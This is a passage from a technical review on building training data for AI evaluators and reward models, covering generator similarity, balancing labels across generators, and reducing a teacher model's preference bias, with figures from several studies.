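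Reducing a generator's share of the training data weakens its influence but does not remove it. The team kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share generated by the related model from 10% to 30%, 50% and 70%. The remaining examples were either human writing or answers from the many models in UltraFeedback. In both cases, the score rose with the related model's share, and the team found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

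Rewriting the texts also helped only partly. Qwen3 8B rewrote the students' answers to remove one kind of cue at a time, and Gemini 2.0 replaced the older Gemini as a judge. For the GPT–Gemini pairing, removing style cues such as tone and sentence rhythm lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and removing characteristic wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8% and never fell below 14.5%. A developer who paraphrases all training text with one model should therefore expect some of the original styles to survive, mixed with the paraphraser's own.

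Another comparison in the study suggests that students pick up more of a model's preferences from its text than from its labels. The team first trained a student on human-written answers, then used DPO on pairs of existing answers that GPT-4o or Gemini had ranked but not written. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to imitate the models' text. The training method also differed, so the text may not explain all of the difference.

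### Measuring likeness by shared mistakes

Developers rarely publish everything their models learned from, so kinship often has to be inferred from behaviour. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how models answer multiple-choice questions and correct for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

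To get the observed agreement, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated:

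chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and k is the number of options. Suppose two models are each certain of every answer and right on 80% of five-option questions. They would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 79%, the similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.4. Correcting for chance keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right, so the measure responds to whether they also choose the same wrong answers.

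Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models might also be better, so the team held accuracy constant. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

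This may come from shared mistakes rather than a taste for familiar prose. A judge with no answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, which is close to what Roytburg and colleagues found about apparent self-preference. Shared mistakes also create a separate problem when choosing generators. If every model in the pool makes the same mistake on a prompt, no pair contains the right answer, and the evaluator can't learn to reject the mistake even from perfect labels.

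The best models from different companies still tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes were. Weaker models would add different errors to the pool, but they would also lose most of their comparisons, which makes the labels harder to balance.

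The study is correlational, and multiple-choice answers give no information about prose style. To check for similar styles, a developer could train a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues used and see which generators it confuses. If it can barely distinguish two models, as with the Llama and Gemma models that Sun and colleagues trained on the same dialogues, using both would add little stylistic variety.

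### Habits that every generator shares

Choosing different language models cannot remove a habit that all of them share. Suppose every generator restates the question at the start of nearly every answer. Both answers in nearly every pair then contain the restatement, so its effect on their scores cancels out in the pairwise loss. Training neither rewards nor penalises the habit, and the evaluator keeps the preference it inherited from its base model. That preference affects results only when the evaluator scores text without the habit, such as human writing.

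In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such convergence in answers to 100 open-ended requests. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

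Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, but note that it is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the earlier paper treated as convergence. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

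The clearest sign of convergence is independent of these measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river, and both studied ideas more than style. The evidence makes a style common to all models plausible but doesn't show how strong it is.

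Adding human writing as a remedy can create a new shortcut if people write only the good examples. Some datasets for training evaluators to check whether a summary agrees with its article have this flaw. One is Falsesum, which *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) compared with other training sets for this task. Falsesum's correct examples come from human summaries, and its incorrect ones are human summaries in which a model has replaced some phrases, so any trace of machine editing predicts the label.

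The team measured ROC-AUC, the chance, in percent, that a random correct summary gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. An evaluator trained on 100,000 Falsesum examples reached 87.2 on articles from the same news source as its training data, but only 69.7 on articles from another source. One trained only on general reasoning questions reached 85.0 on the articles from the other source. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that methods like Falsesum overfit to the articles they were built from. The authorship shortcut may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of overfitting to the articles.

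They did separate the effect of the summaries' source from the effect of label quality. When they replaced the edited human summaries with model-written ones, and added label errors to match Falsesum's estimated error rate, the average score rose from 80.8 to 85.5. For an evaluator that will mostly judge machine-written text, errors made by models were better training material than artificial errors in human text. The experiment provides no evidence about unaltered human writing.

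Unaltered human answers need balancing too. The POLLUX experts scored some on a scale from 0 to 2, alongside answers from seven models. Overall, the human answers averaged 1.553 and the best model's averaged 1.542. But the human answers scored higher in literary writing (1.550 to 1.413) and lower in giving recommendations (1.391 to 1.647). If a developer added such answers to a training set, human authorship would tend to predict a win on literary prompts and a loss on requests for recommendations, even though the overall averages nearly matched.

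Human writing is also slow to produce. The POLLUX experts took about two hours to write a typical prompt from scratch. That effort makes sense if the evaluator will score people's work. In that case, it also makes sense to collect both weak and strong human answers for each kind of task. If the evaluator will only compare language models, the money is better spent on labels, because a habit that all the models share can't favour one of them.

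### How much to take from each generator

A larger pool of models doesn't require more generated text if the pipeline draws two or four models at random for each prompt, as JudgeLM and UltraFeedback do. Melikidze and colleagues instead generated answers from all 30 models for every prompt, and they name the computation required as a drawback.

Random draws give every model an equal share of the text, which is a reasonable default only if the models are unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues counted metaphors by their "effective number", and the same calculation works for model families. The effective number is e^H, where H = −Σ s ln s and s is each family's share of the text. If ten models have equal shares, but seven come from one family and the other three from three different families, the effective number of families is 2.6. Giving each of the four families a quarter of the text would raise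 it to 4.

Generators that supply equal amounts of text can still differ in how often that text gets a good label. TrueTeacher illustrates this because it lists the labels for each generator. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of Google's T5 model to write summaries and had all five summarise the same news articles. A much larger model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. The last column below shows how many summaries would remain if the two labels were balanced within each summariser's output.

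| Summariser | Consistent | Inconsistent | Share consistent | Left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 85.6% | 78,846 |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 83.4% | 91,324 |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 70.5% | 163,972 |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 57.6% | 236,960 |
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 31.7% | 176,258 |
| All | 907,899 | 475,563 | 65.6% | 747,360 |

The five summarisers contributed nearly equal shares of the text, but knowing which one wrote a summary still helps predict its label. Guessing "inconsistent" for T5-small and "consistent" for the other four is right for 1,009,782 of the 1,383,462 summaries, a source-only accuracy of 73.0%. Always guessing "consistent" is right 65.6% of the time, so knowing the summariser adds 7.4 percentage points.

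Gekhman and colleagues balanced the labels across the whole dataset by keeping all 475,563 inconsistent summaries and drawing an equal number of consistent ones at random. This keeps about 52% of each summariser's consistent summaries, which leaves T5-11B with roughly three consistent summaries for every inconsistent one and T5-small with about one for every four. Guessing the label from the summariser would then be right about 68.7% of the time, down from 73.0% before balancing, but a guess that ignores the summariser would be right only 50% of the time. Balancing the totals therefore raised the advantage of using this shortcut from 7.4 points to 18.7.

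To remove it, the developer has to balance each summariser separately, keeping all the summaries with its rarer label and sampling the same number with the other label. For T5-11B, that leaves 39,423 summaries with each label. Source-only accuracy falls to 50%, and 747,360 summaries remain, or 54% of the original set. Losing the rest would probably do little harm, since the evaluator averaged 86.4 when trained on 100,000 examples and 87.8 when trained on the full set.

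A developer with too little data to discard any can keep every summary and give the rarer label more weight. Each inconsistent summary by T5-11B would count 5.9 times as much as a consistent one, and so would any mistake in those labels.

Balancing also makes the evaluator's output harder to interpret as a probability. T5-11B writes accurate summaries more often than T5-small. An evaluator that used this difference would make fewer mistakes on these five models, but a neutral evaluator can't use it. If its score is meant to represent the chance that a summary is accurate, the developer must recalibrate it on data with realistic proportions.

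Label errors limit how much balancing can help. When specialists checked 100 of the summaries, they found that 98% of the "inconsistent" labels were right but only 80% of the "consistent" ones. Balancing makes "consistent", T5-small's rarer label, half of that model's examples, and many of those summaries may be mislabelled.

Adding TrueTeacher's data to general reasoning data raised the average score of an 11-billion-parameter evaluator from 82.7 to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM, which had supplied the labels and was about 50 times larger, scored 84.9. TrueTeacher was also the only synthetic dataset in the comparison that improved results on articles from a different source. Gekhman and colleagues credit the use of model-written summaries, which vary more than edited ones.

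No experiment removed any of the five English summarisers or used one alone, so their individual contributions are unknown. The multilingual version used a single summariser, and its data still improved results in 35 of 45 languages, so one generator can evidently provide useful training text. It is unknown whether using five made the English evaluator fairer. They would be a weak test of diversity anyway, because all five were T5 models trained on the same summaries.

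### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Building preference pairs also requires a rule for choosing which answers to pair. Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules on the same prompts. They used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, with DPO, a text-writing model. The gains below are relative to the untrained starting model, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four benchmarks for the text-writing model.

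| How the pair is chosen | Answers to score per prompt | Gain as a reward model | Gain as a writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B always beats Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| Two answers at random | 2 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

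Always marking the strong model's answer as chosen is the easiest rule to apply because it needs no labels. It produced the best writer in the comparison and the worst evaluator. A writer can benefit from imitating everything about a strong model's answers, including their style. For an evaluator, this rule makes source-only accuracy 100%, so it can pick the chosen answer just by recognising which model wrote it, and it never sees the weaker model's answer win. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the evaluator's poor result to the narrowness of the data.

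DeltaUCB, the best rule for evaluators, has a judge score only two answers per prompt. A provisional reward model first predicts the quality of all 30 answers and the uncertainty of each prediction. The pipeline then selects the pair in which one answer is most likely to beat the other, assuming the estimates err in that answer's favour. The judge labels this pair, and the provisional model is trained on the result. The team attributes the success of such rules to the clear difference in quality between the two answers, which makes the labels less noisy.

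The same preference for large gaps could strengthen the authorship shortcut. If the pipeline pairs a very good answer with a very bad one, strong models will tend to supply the good answers and weak models the bad ones. Melikidze and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often each generator won, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer who adopts the rule should count each generator's wins before training.

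### Mixing generators and balancing their wins

Under this rule, a judge labels pairs of answers from different generators, and the developer discards pairs until each generator wins as often as it loses against each opponent. If the stronger of two generators wins a share w of their pairs, the developer keeps a share 2(1 − w). That is 80% of the pairs at a win rate of 60%, but only 10% at a win rate of 95%, even though the judge must label every pair first.

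Discarding pairs to balance the wins also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose generator A is truly better than B in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge mislabels 10% of pairs regardless of which generator wrote the better answer. The judge then records 18 wins for B, of which 9 are errors, and 82 for A, of which 1 is an error. Balancing keeps all 18 of B's wins and only 18 of A's, so about 26% of the remaining labels are wrong. If A is better in only 60 of 100 pairs, the share of wrong labels rises only from 10% to 10.6%.

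Both problems are reasons to pair generators of similar ability, preferably on the same kind of prompt. A weak model can still be useful if its texts are paired with those of other weak models. Melikidze and colleagues found pairs with a large gap in quality valuable, but this approach produces fewer of them, so the developer has to accept less clear differences in quality to get balance.

Exact balance is difficult with a large pool of generators. Thirty generators form 435 match-ups, so 60,000 pairs spread over ten kinds of prompt would provide about 14 for each combination of match-up and prompt type, too few to balance reliably. For a reward model, most of the benefit comes from a looser condition, that each generator wins as often as it loses overall. A reward model scores each text separately, so the simplest way for it to use authorship is to give each generator a fixed bonus. If every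 generator's wins equal its losses, these bonuses don't reduce the training loss when authorship is the only information the model has.

A judge that reads both answers together can exploit more than a model that scores each answer separately. Suppose generator A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, with equal numbers of each pair. Every generator wins half the time, and no set of fixed bonuses for the generators can reproduce the results, but a judge that recognises both writers can predict every label. Training data for judges therefore needs balanced wins within each pair of generators, and a smaller pool of generators makes that practical.

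### Pairing a generator with itself

In a same-generator pair, authorship can't predict the label, so source-only accuracy is 50% without discarding anything. The difficulty is finding two answers that differ enough in quality. On problems with checkable solutions, a model that is right with probability p gives one right and one wrong answer in two attempts with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for p = 0.5 but only 18% for p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, eight attempts would produce at least one right and one wrong answer 57% of the time, but would require four times as much text.

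Open-ended prompts are harder because a model often gives similar answers each time. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. When two answers are nearly identical, a judge has little reason to prefer one, so many labels will be close to arbitrary. The developer can create a difference deliberately. For the Self-Taught Evaluator, Wang and colleagues had Mixtral answer an altered prompt and used the result as the rejected answer. Such an answer may be well written but off topic, so the evaluator could learn more about relevance than about other kinds of quality.

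Style can still predict the label in same-generator pairs, for example when a model's longer answers are more often right. These pairs also can't correct an evaluator's existing bias towards one generator. If the evaluator added five points to every text from A, both scores in each pair of A's texts would rise equally and the loss would not change. An evaluator whose base model favoured A would therefore still favour A after training.

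Balanced pairs from different generators do penalise such a bonus. Suppose the better answer scores one point higher on merit, and A and B each write it half the time. Without a bonus, the average loss is 0.31. If A's answers get two extra points, the better answer scores three points higher when A wrote it and one point lower when B did, and the average loss rises to 0.68. Training therefore pushes the bonus back towards zero.

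Same-generator pairs and balanced pairs complement each other, because recognising the author doesn't help an evaluator judge a same-generator pair, and balanced pairs put the generators' scores on a common scale. NVIDIA combined answers from several models with pairs from its best one, but it did so to train an assistant and did not balance the wins by generator. A developer training an evaluator could start with same-generator pairs wherever a program can check the answers, and spend the labelling budget on pairs from different models of similar strength.

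## Labelling the texts without passing on one teacher's taste

Even with thirty unrelated generators and balanced wins, an evaluator can learn a bias if one model, the teacher, labels every pair. The earlier calculations for a mixed pool assumed that labels depend only on quality. Suppose instead that the teacher favours headings, which are unrelated to quality here. In half the pairs only one answer has a heading, and the teacher picks that answer 70% of the time. Choosing the answer with a heading, and guessing at random in the other pairs, would then match the label in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60% of all pairs. An evaluator trained on headings alone would learn to add ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, to the score of an answer that has one. Adding generators doesn't weaken this shortcut, because the calculation doesn't depend on their number.

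Balancing the generators' wins only slightly reduces the effect of the teacher's taste. Suppose generator A uses headings in 80% of its texts and B in 30%, and their answers are equally good. If the teacher's preference for headings makes A win 60% of their pairs, discarding a third of A's wins gives A and B equal wins. But in the remaining pairs where only one answer has a heading, that answer still wins 63% of the time. Pairing answers from the same generator doesn't solve the problem either, because the teacher can still prefer whichever answer has the heading.

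### A test in which GPT-4 wrote every worse answer

Liu and colleagues define teacher preference bias by comparing two probabilities:

P(the judge picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(the teacher's answer is better)

They trace it to the teacher's bias towards its own answers, which the judge learns from the training data. To measure it, they used about 3,400 answer pairs from the public set used to train the judge Auto-J and 2,000 from another public set, Preference Collection. Both sets include answers by GPT-4. GPT-4 had already labelled and critiqued these pairs, and the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge them too. They then fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, separately on each version, so that only the teacher's judgements differed.

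The bias test uses pairs from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) that were designed to mislead judges. For some pairs, GPT-4 altered an instruction and answered the altered version, while the answer to the original came from a weaker model or an existing reference. GPT-4's answer was therefore polished but off topic. For others, the team told GPT-4 to answer badly, for instance by including a false fact or leaving out something necessary. Liu and colleagues kept pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, so a judge that favours GPT-4's prose gets a low score.

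Before training, Mistral picked the better answer in 0.322 of the pairs. After training on the Auto-J pairs, its accuracy fell to 0.269 with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and 0.182 with GPT-4. After training on the Preference Collection pairs, it fell to 0.314 and 0.253. But GPT-4's students did better on a benchmark of human votes, scoring 0.700 and 0.734 after training on the two sets, compared with 0.695 and 0.681 for GPT-3.5's. A developer who chose a teacher only by agreement with people would have picked the one that produced more bias.

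All the scores on the bias test are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, partly because of how Park and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept only pairs that at least one of two weaker judges got wrong. One of those judges was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the selection probably lowers its student's score too. The differences between judges are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

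A low score could also reflect either a taste for GPT-4's prose or a failure to notice errors. The test doesn't include an equally poor answer from another model, the comparison that Roytburg and colleagues call for. Park and colleagues' dataset contains 1,044 pairs in which Claude 3 Opus wrote the worse answer, which could have served as a rough comparison. The gap between the two teachers is firmer evidence, because both students learned from the same answers.

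### Bias in the labels and bias in the critiques

A teacher can pass on its taste by picking the wrong answer or giving the wrong reasons for the right one. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer and retrained the judges on them. With identical labels, the judge taught by GPT-4 still scored lower than the one taught by GPT-3.5, by 0.180 to 0.230 on the Auto-J pairs and 0.247 to 0.320 on Preference Collection.

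When the labels agreed, the gap between teachers fell from 0.087 to 0.050 on the Auto-J pairs but grew from 0.061 to 0.073 on Preference Collection. Only the Auto-J result therefore supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that labels and critiques both contribute. Even there, the gap narrowed because GPT-3.5's student got worse, while GPT-4's did not change. The experiment is good evidence that critiques carry bias but weaker evidence about labels, because two models from the same developer may agree on a biased label.

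The critiques suggest how this happens. In one training example, GPT-4 compared two fact-checks and, under the heading "citation", credited one for mentioning climate change, although that fact-check cited no source. The trained judge reasoned similarly on the bias test. When it compared answers to a request for two persuasive essay topics, it chose a long text about classroom debates and praised its vividness and depth of knowledge.

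Deleting such passages may not remove everything a student can learn from a teacher's writing. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained teachers on opinion data, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated tasks. The students' opinions moved towards their teachers'. On one task, this might have happened because the teachers answered "1" too often or too rarely, and the opinion questions also had numbered options. But the students' opinions also moved towards their teachers' after training on answers to MMLU, a knowledge test with lettered options, where the teachers' choice of letters had changed much less. These students were not evaluators, so the result only suggests that critiques could pass on preferences that no reader would spot.

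A developer could leave out the critiques. Reward models already learn from labels alone, so they can't pick up a teacher's taste from its critiques. The choice is harder for judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges that first learned only verdicts with judges that first learned a teacher's reasoning, and then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning. The judges that had learned reasoning showed less bias, and GPT-4o was the best teacher of those tested. The study measured a range of biases but not whether judges favoured their teacher's text, so learning a teacher's reasoning may make a judge less biased overall but more partial to that teacher.

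### Removing doubtful labels and rewriting the critiques

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a second model, the assistant, which has no particular bias toward the teacher's answers. They tried GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5 7B in this role, with GPT-4 as the teacher.

The procedure starts with the labels. The assistant judges every pair, and the pairs on which it agrees with GPT-4 become training data for a small auxiliary model, Llama 2 7B, which learns from them through DPO. Its hidden reward then gives each pair a margin:

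margin = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Here π is the auxiliary model and π_ref is the same model before training. A margin of 5 means that training increased the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's about 148-fold. The team discarded pairs whose margin fell below a threshold, because they considered a label doubtful if its margin was small or negative.

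Next, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers without saying which is better. It then combines this list with GPT-4's critique to write a new comparison. Finally, Mistral learns from the remaining labels and these rewritten critiques.

The table shows the results on the Auto-J pairs. The last column averages the six ordinary accuracy tests in the study. Where that column has two figures, the left one is for GPT-3.5 as the second model.

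| What Mistral 7B learned from | Bias test, second model GPT-3.5 | Bias test, second model Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4's judgements | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.74 |
| The second model's judgements | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Both models' judgements, simply mixed | 0.194 | 0.335 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| GPT-4's judgements without the doubtful labels | 0.207 | 0.204 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
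| Two separate judges with averaged weights | 0.293 | 0.340 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| The full method | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.77 / 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues say simple mixing works poorly because it keeps biased and conflicting judgements. That fits the result with GPT-3.5, where the mixture scored 0.194, hardly better than GPT-4 alone at 0.182. The mixture with Qwen scored 0.335, much closer to Qwen's own 0.360 than to GPT-4's score. A mixture's score therefore doesn't reliably fall halfway between its two teachers' scores, and it depends heavily on the choice of second teacher.

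Qwen's judgements alone also did better on the bias test than a mix of Qwen's and GPT-4's, and came within 0.013 of the full method. Replacing GPT-4 with a small open model therefore gave most of the improvement, though it lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points. Trying another teacher is a sensible first step for a developer who suspects teacher preference bias.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing down beforehand what each pair's label should reward improved the labels that language models gave and helped avoid such conflicts. Two teachers that grade by the same written criteria should therefore contradict each other less often.

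Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. On the bias test, filtering the labels alone scored 0.274 and rewriting the critiques alone scored 0.335, compared with 0.391 for both together. On most of the ordinary tests, filtering the labels helped more than rewriting the critiques. The bias-test score was also higher when the assistant looked for serious flaws first than when it merely rephrased GPT-4's critique (0.320) or combined that critique with its own (0.271).

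The best result depends on the threshold. The method scored 0.391 with a threshold of 5, but only 0.277 with 0 and 0.239 with 10, both worse than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the low threshold removed too few bad labels and the high one left too little data. They compared thresholds on the same tests they used to report the method's success, so 0.391 may be somewhat too high. Even at that score, the judge chose GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in about six of ten pairs. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4 as the main teacher and only Mistral as the student, and they leave open how strong the bias is with Claude or DeepSeek models as teachers.

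### Labels from checkable answers

If a program can check an answer, no teacher has to label it. Programs can check much of mathematics and programming, but little of what people ask for in essays or advice. These checks also don't produce critiques, so a developer who wants a judge that explains its decisions still needs critiques written by a teacher.

*Learn from Whoever Is Right* (2026) offers a way to combine the two. Its method trains a model on several teachers, but on each problem it uses only those that answered correctly. Other ways of combining teachers can give a mistaken teacher as much weight as a correct one. The method trains problem-solving models, but a developer could apply the same rule to a judge by keeping a critique only if its verdict matched the known answer. Liu and colleagues' experiment with identical labels gives a reason not to rely on this rule alone, because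 a critique can reach the right verdict and still praise style.

A developer can also build pairs of answers knowing in advance which one is worse, as in the Self-Taught Evaluator. Park and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B judge on 268,000 existing preference examples, with and without 8,504 of their misleading pairs, which were built this way. Adding the pairs raised the judge's accuracy from 66.3% to 85.0% on a small test of six judge biases, such as a preference for long answers or for impressive detail. Auto-J scored 37.5% on the same test. Park and colleagues suggest that judges like Auto-J do badly because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in their training data.

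Park and colleagues' own data has the opposite imbalance. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer in 7,460 of the 8,504 pairs (88%), while various other sources supplied the chosen ones. An evaluator could lower its training loss by marking down GPT-4's style, and it would then do well on Liu and colleagues' bias test without judging any better. Park and colleagues acknowledge that counter-examples can introduce the opposite bias, and recommend their dataset only as a supplement. Using the same several generators for both the good and the bad answers would avoid this.

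### Labels from people

Human labels remove the AI teacher from the process. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 examples with human preferences, covering science, programming and several languages. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier reward models. Good evaluators evidently don't need an AI teacher, but these tests measured accuracy, not whether the evaluators treated text from different models equally.

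Human annotators also have stylistic preferences. In the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators usually picked it. If one generator writes more lists than the others, such labels favour it just as a teacher's would. Human labels are also expensive, as the POLLUX team found, and they become less reliable as models take on tasks that annotators can't check. With a limited budget, it is reasonable to have people label the pairs on which AI teachers disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because mistakes the teachers share would otherwise go unnoticed.

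### What several teachers can cancel out

Adding teachers works only on the part of their bias that they don't share. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, puts this in a formula. If each teacher's error consists of a bias common to all of them and a bias of its own, the expected squared bias of the average of m teachers is

shared² + individual² / m

where "individual²" stands for the average squared size of the teachers' own biases. This assumes that the teachers' own biases are unrelated and point in no common direction. If both terms equal 4, one teacher has a squared bias of 8, two have 6 and five have 4.8. No number of teachers brings it below 4.

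Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. For every pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors and averaged the results to get φ. The number of independent votes to which k judges amount is then

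effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes (9/4.13). Five judges are worth nearly two, and an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.391).

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the majority did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the overlap. Agreement between two teachers, which Liu and colleagues' method treats as a sign of a reliable label, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. But Kohli measured errors of judgement, and teachers' tastes in style could overlap more or less than those errors do.

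Models do share a preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written description of a product, research paper or film and one written by one of the five. Each model judged its own descriptions and those of the other four. After allowing for the fact that some models write more attractive text, models picked their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' descriptions (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

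The shared preference was far larger. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Averaging these five models' judgments to label the texts would barely reduce that preference, which matters if the evaluator will also score human writing.

These results don't contradict Liu and colleagues. The models chose between short promotional texts, and an advantage of two or three points would have been too small for the experiment to detect. A teacher can also favour its own answers simply because they have more of the features that all models rate highly. In that case, a second teacher with the same preferences would not help, which may be why adding GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had so little effect.

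The closest experiment on training with several judges is in *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to write a scoring guide for each question, which a small fixed judge then applied to two answers. The model was rewarded when its guide led the judge to score the preferred answer higher. The preferred answers mostly came from a later stage of the model's own training, so no teacher labelled the answers. In the basic version the judge was Qwen3 1.7B, and the guides might have come to suit that one judge. The team therefore also trained with five small judges from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

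They tried three rewards for the five-judge version. The first used the average gap between the judges' scores for the two answers, plus a bonus for correct formatting. The second added a bonus when the judges agreed. The third counted only how many judges preferred the right answer and how far they agreed beyond chance. The table shows how accurately two judges outside the training group ranked answers using the resulting guides.

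| Training of the guide writer | Qwen3 8B, RewardBench 2 | Qwen3 8B, JudgeBench | OLMo 3 7B, RewardBench 2 | OLMo 3 7B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 62.4 | 63.4 | 43.9 | 40.2 |
| Five judges: score gap | 61.2 | 62.6 | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| Five judges: score gap and agreement | 61.9 | 66.1 | 39.5 | 31.1 |
| Five judges: votes and agreement | 63.5 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise two gains on JudgeBench from different versions of their method. One version gained 2.7 points with Qwen3 8B but lost 0.5 points on RewardBench 2, and another gained 6.0 points with OLMo 3. The first version lost 9.1 points on JudgeBench with OLMo 3, so their statement that all the five-judge versions consistently beat the single judge is too strong. The version based on votes was the most dependable and never lost more than 0.2 points anywhere in the table. One possible reason is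 that a vote counts the same however extreme a judge's scores are, which keeps any one judge from dominating.

Using several judges can thus make an evaluator's criteria work better for judges not used in its training, but whether it does depends on how their judgements are combined. The experiment didn't measure whether the scores favoured any generator, and it used the judges to reward scoring guides rather than to label answers, so it bears only indirectly on teacher preference bias.

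### The taste of the evaluator's own starting model

Mistral chose GPT-4's worse answer in 68% of the test pairs before it was trained on any of GPT-4's judgements. This is partly because of how Park and colleagues selected the pairs, but a model also has its own preferences before it is trained as an evaluator.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable, and might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Each copy wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

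The researchers measured how predictable a story was by having a language model read it and recording the probability the model gave each next word. When each family's stories were scored by the other family's raw model, the trained OLMo models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the raw OLMo model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising than those of the raw model behind Zephyr. To measure taste, they tested how each judge's probability of picking a story changed with the story's predictability, holding length constant. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

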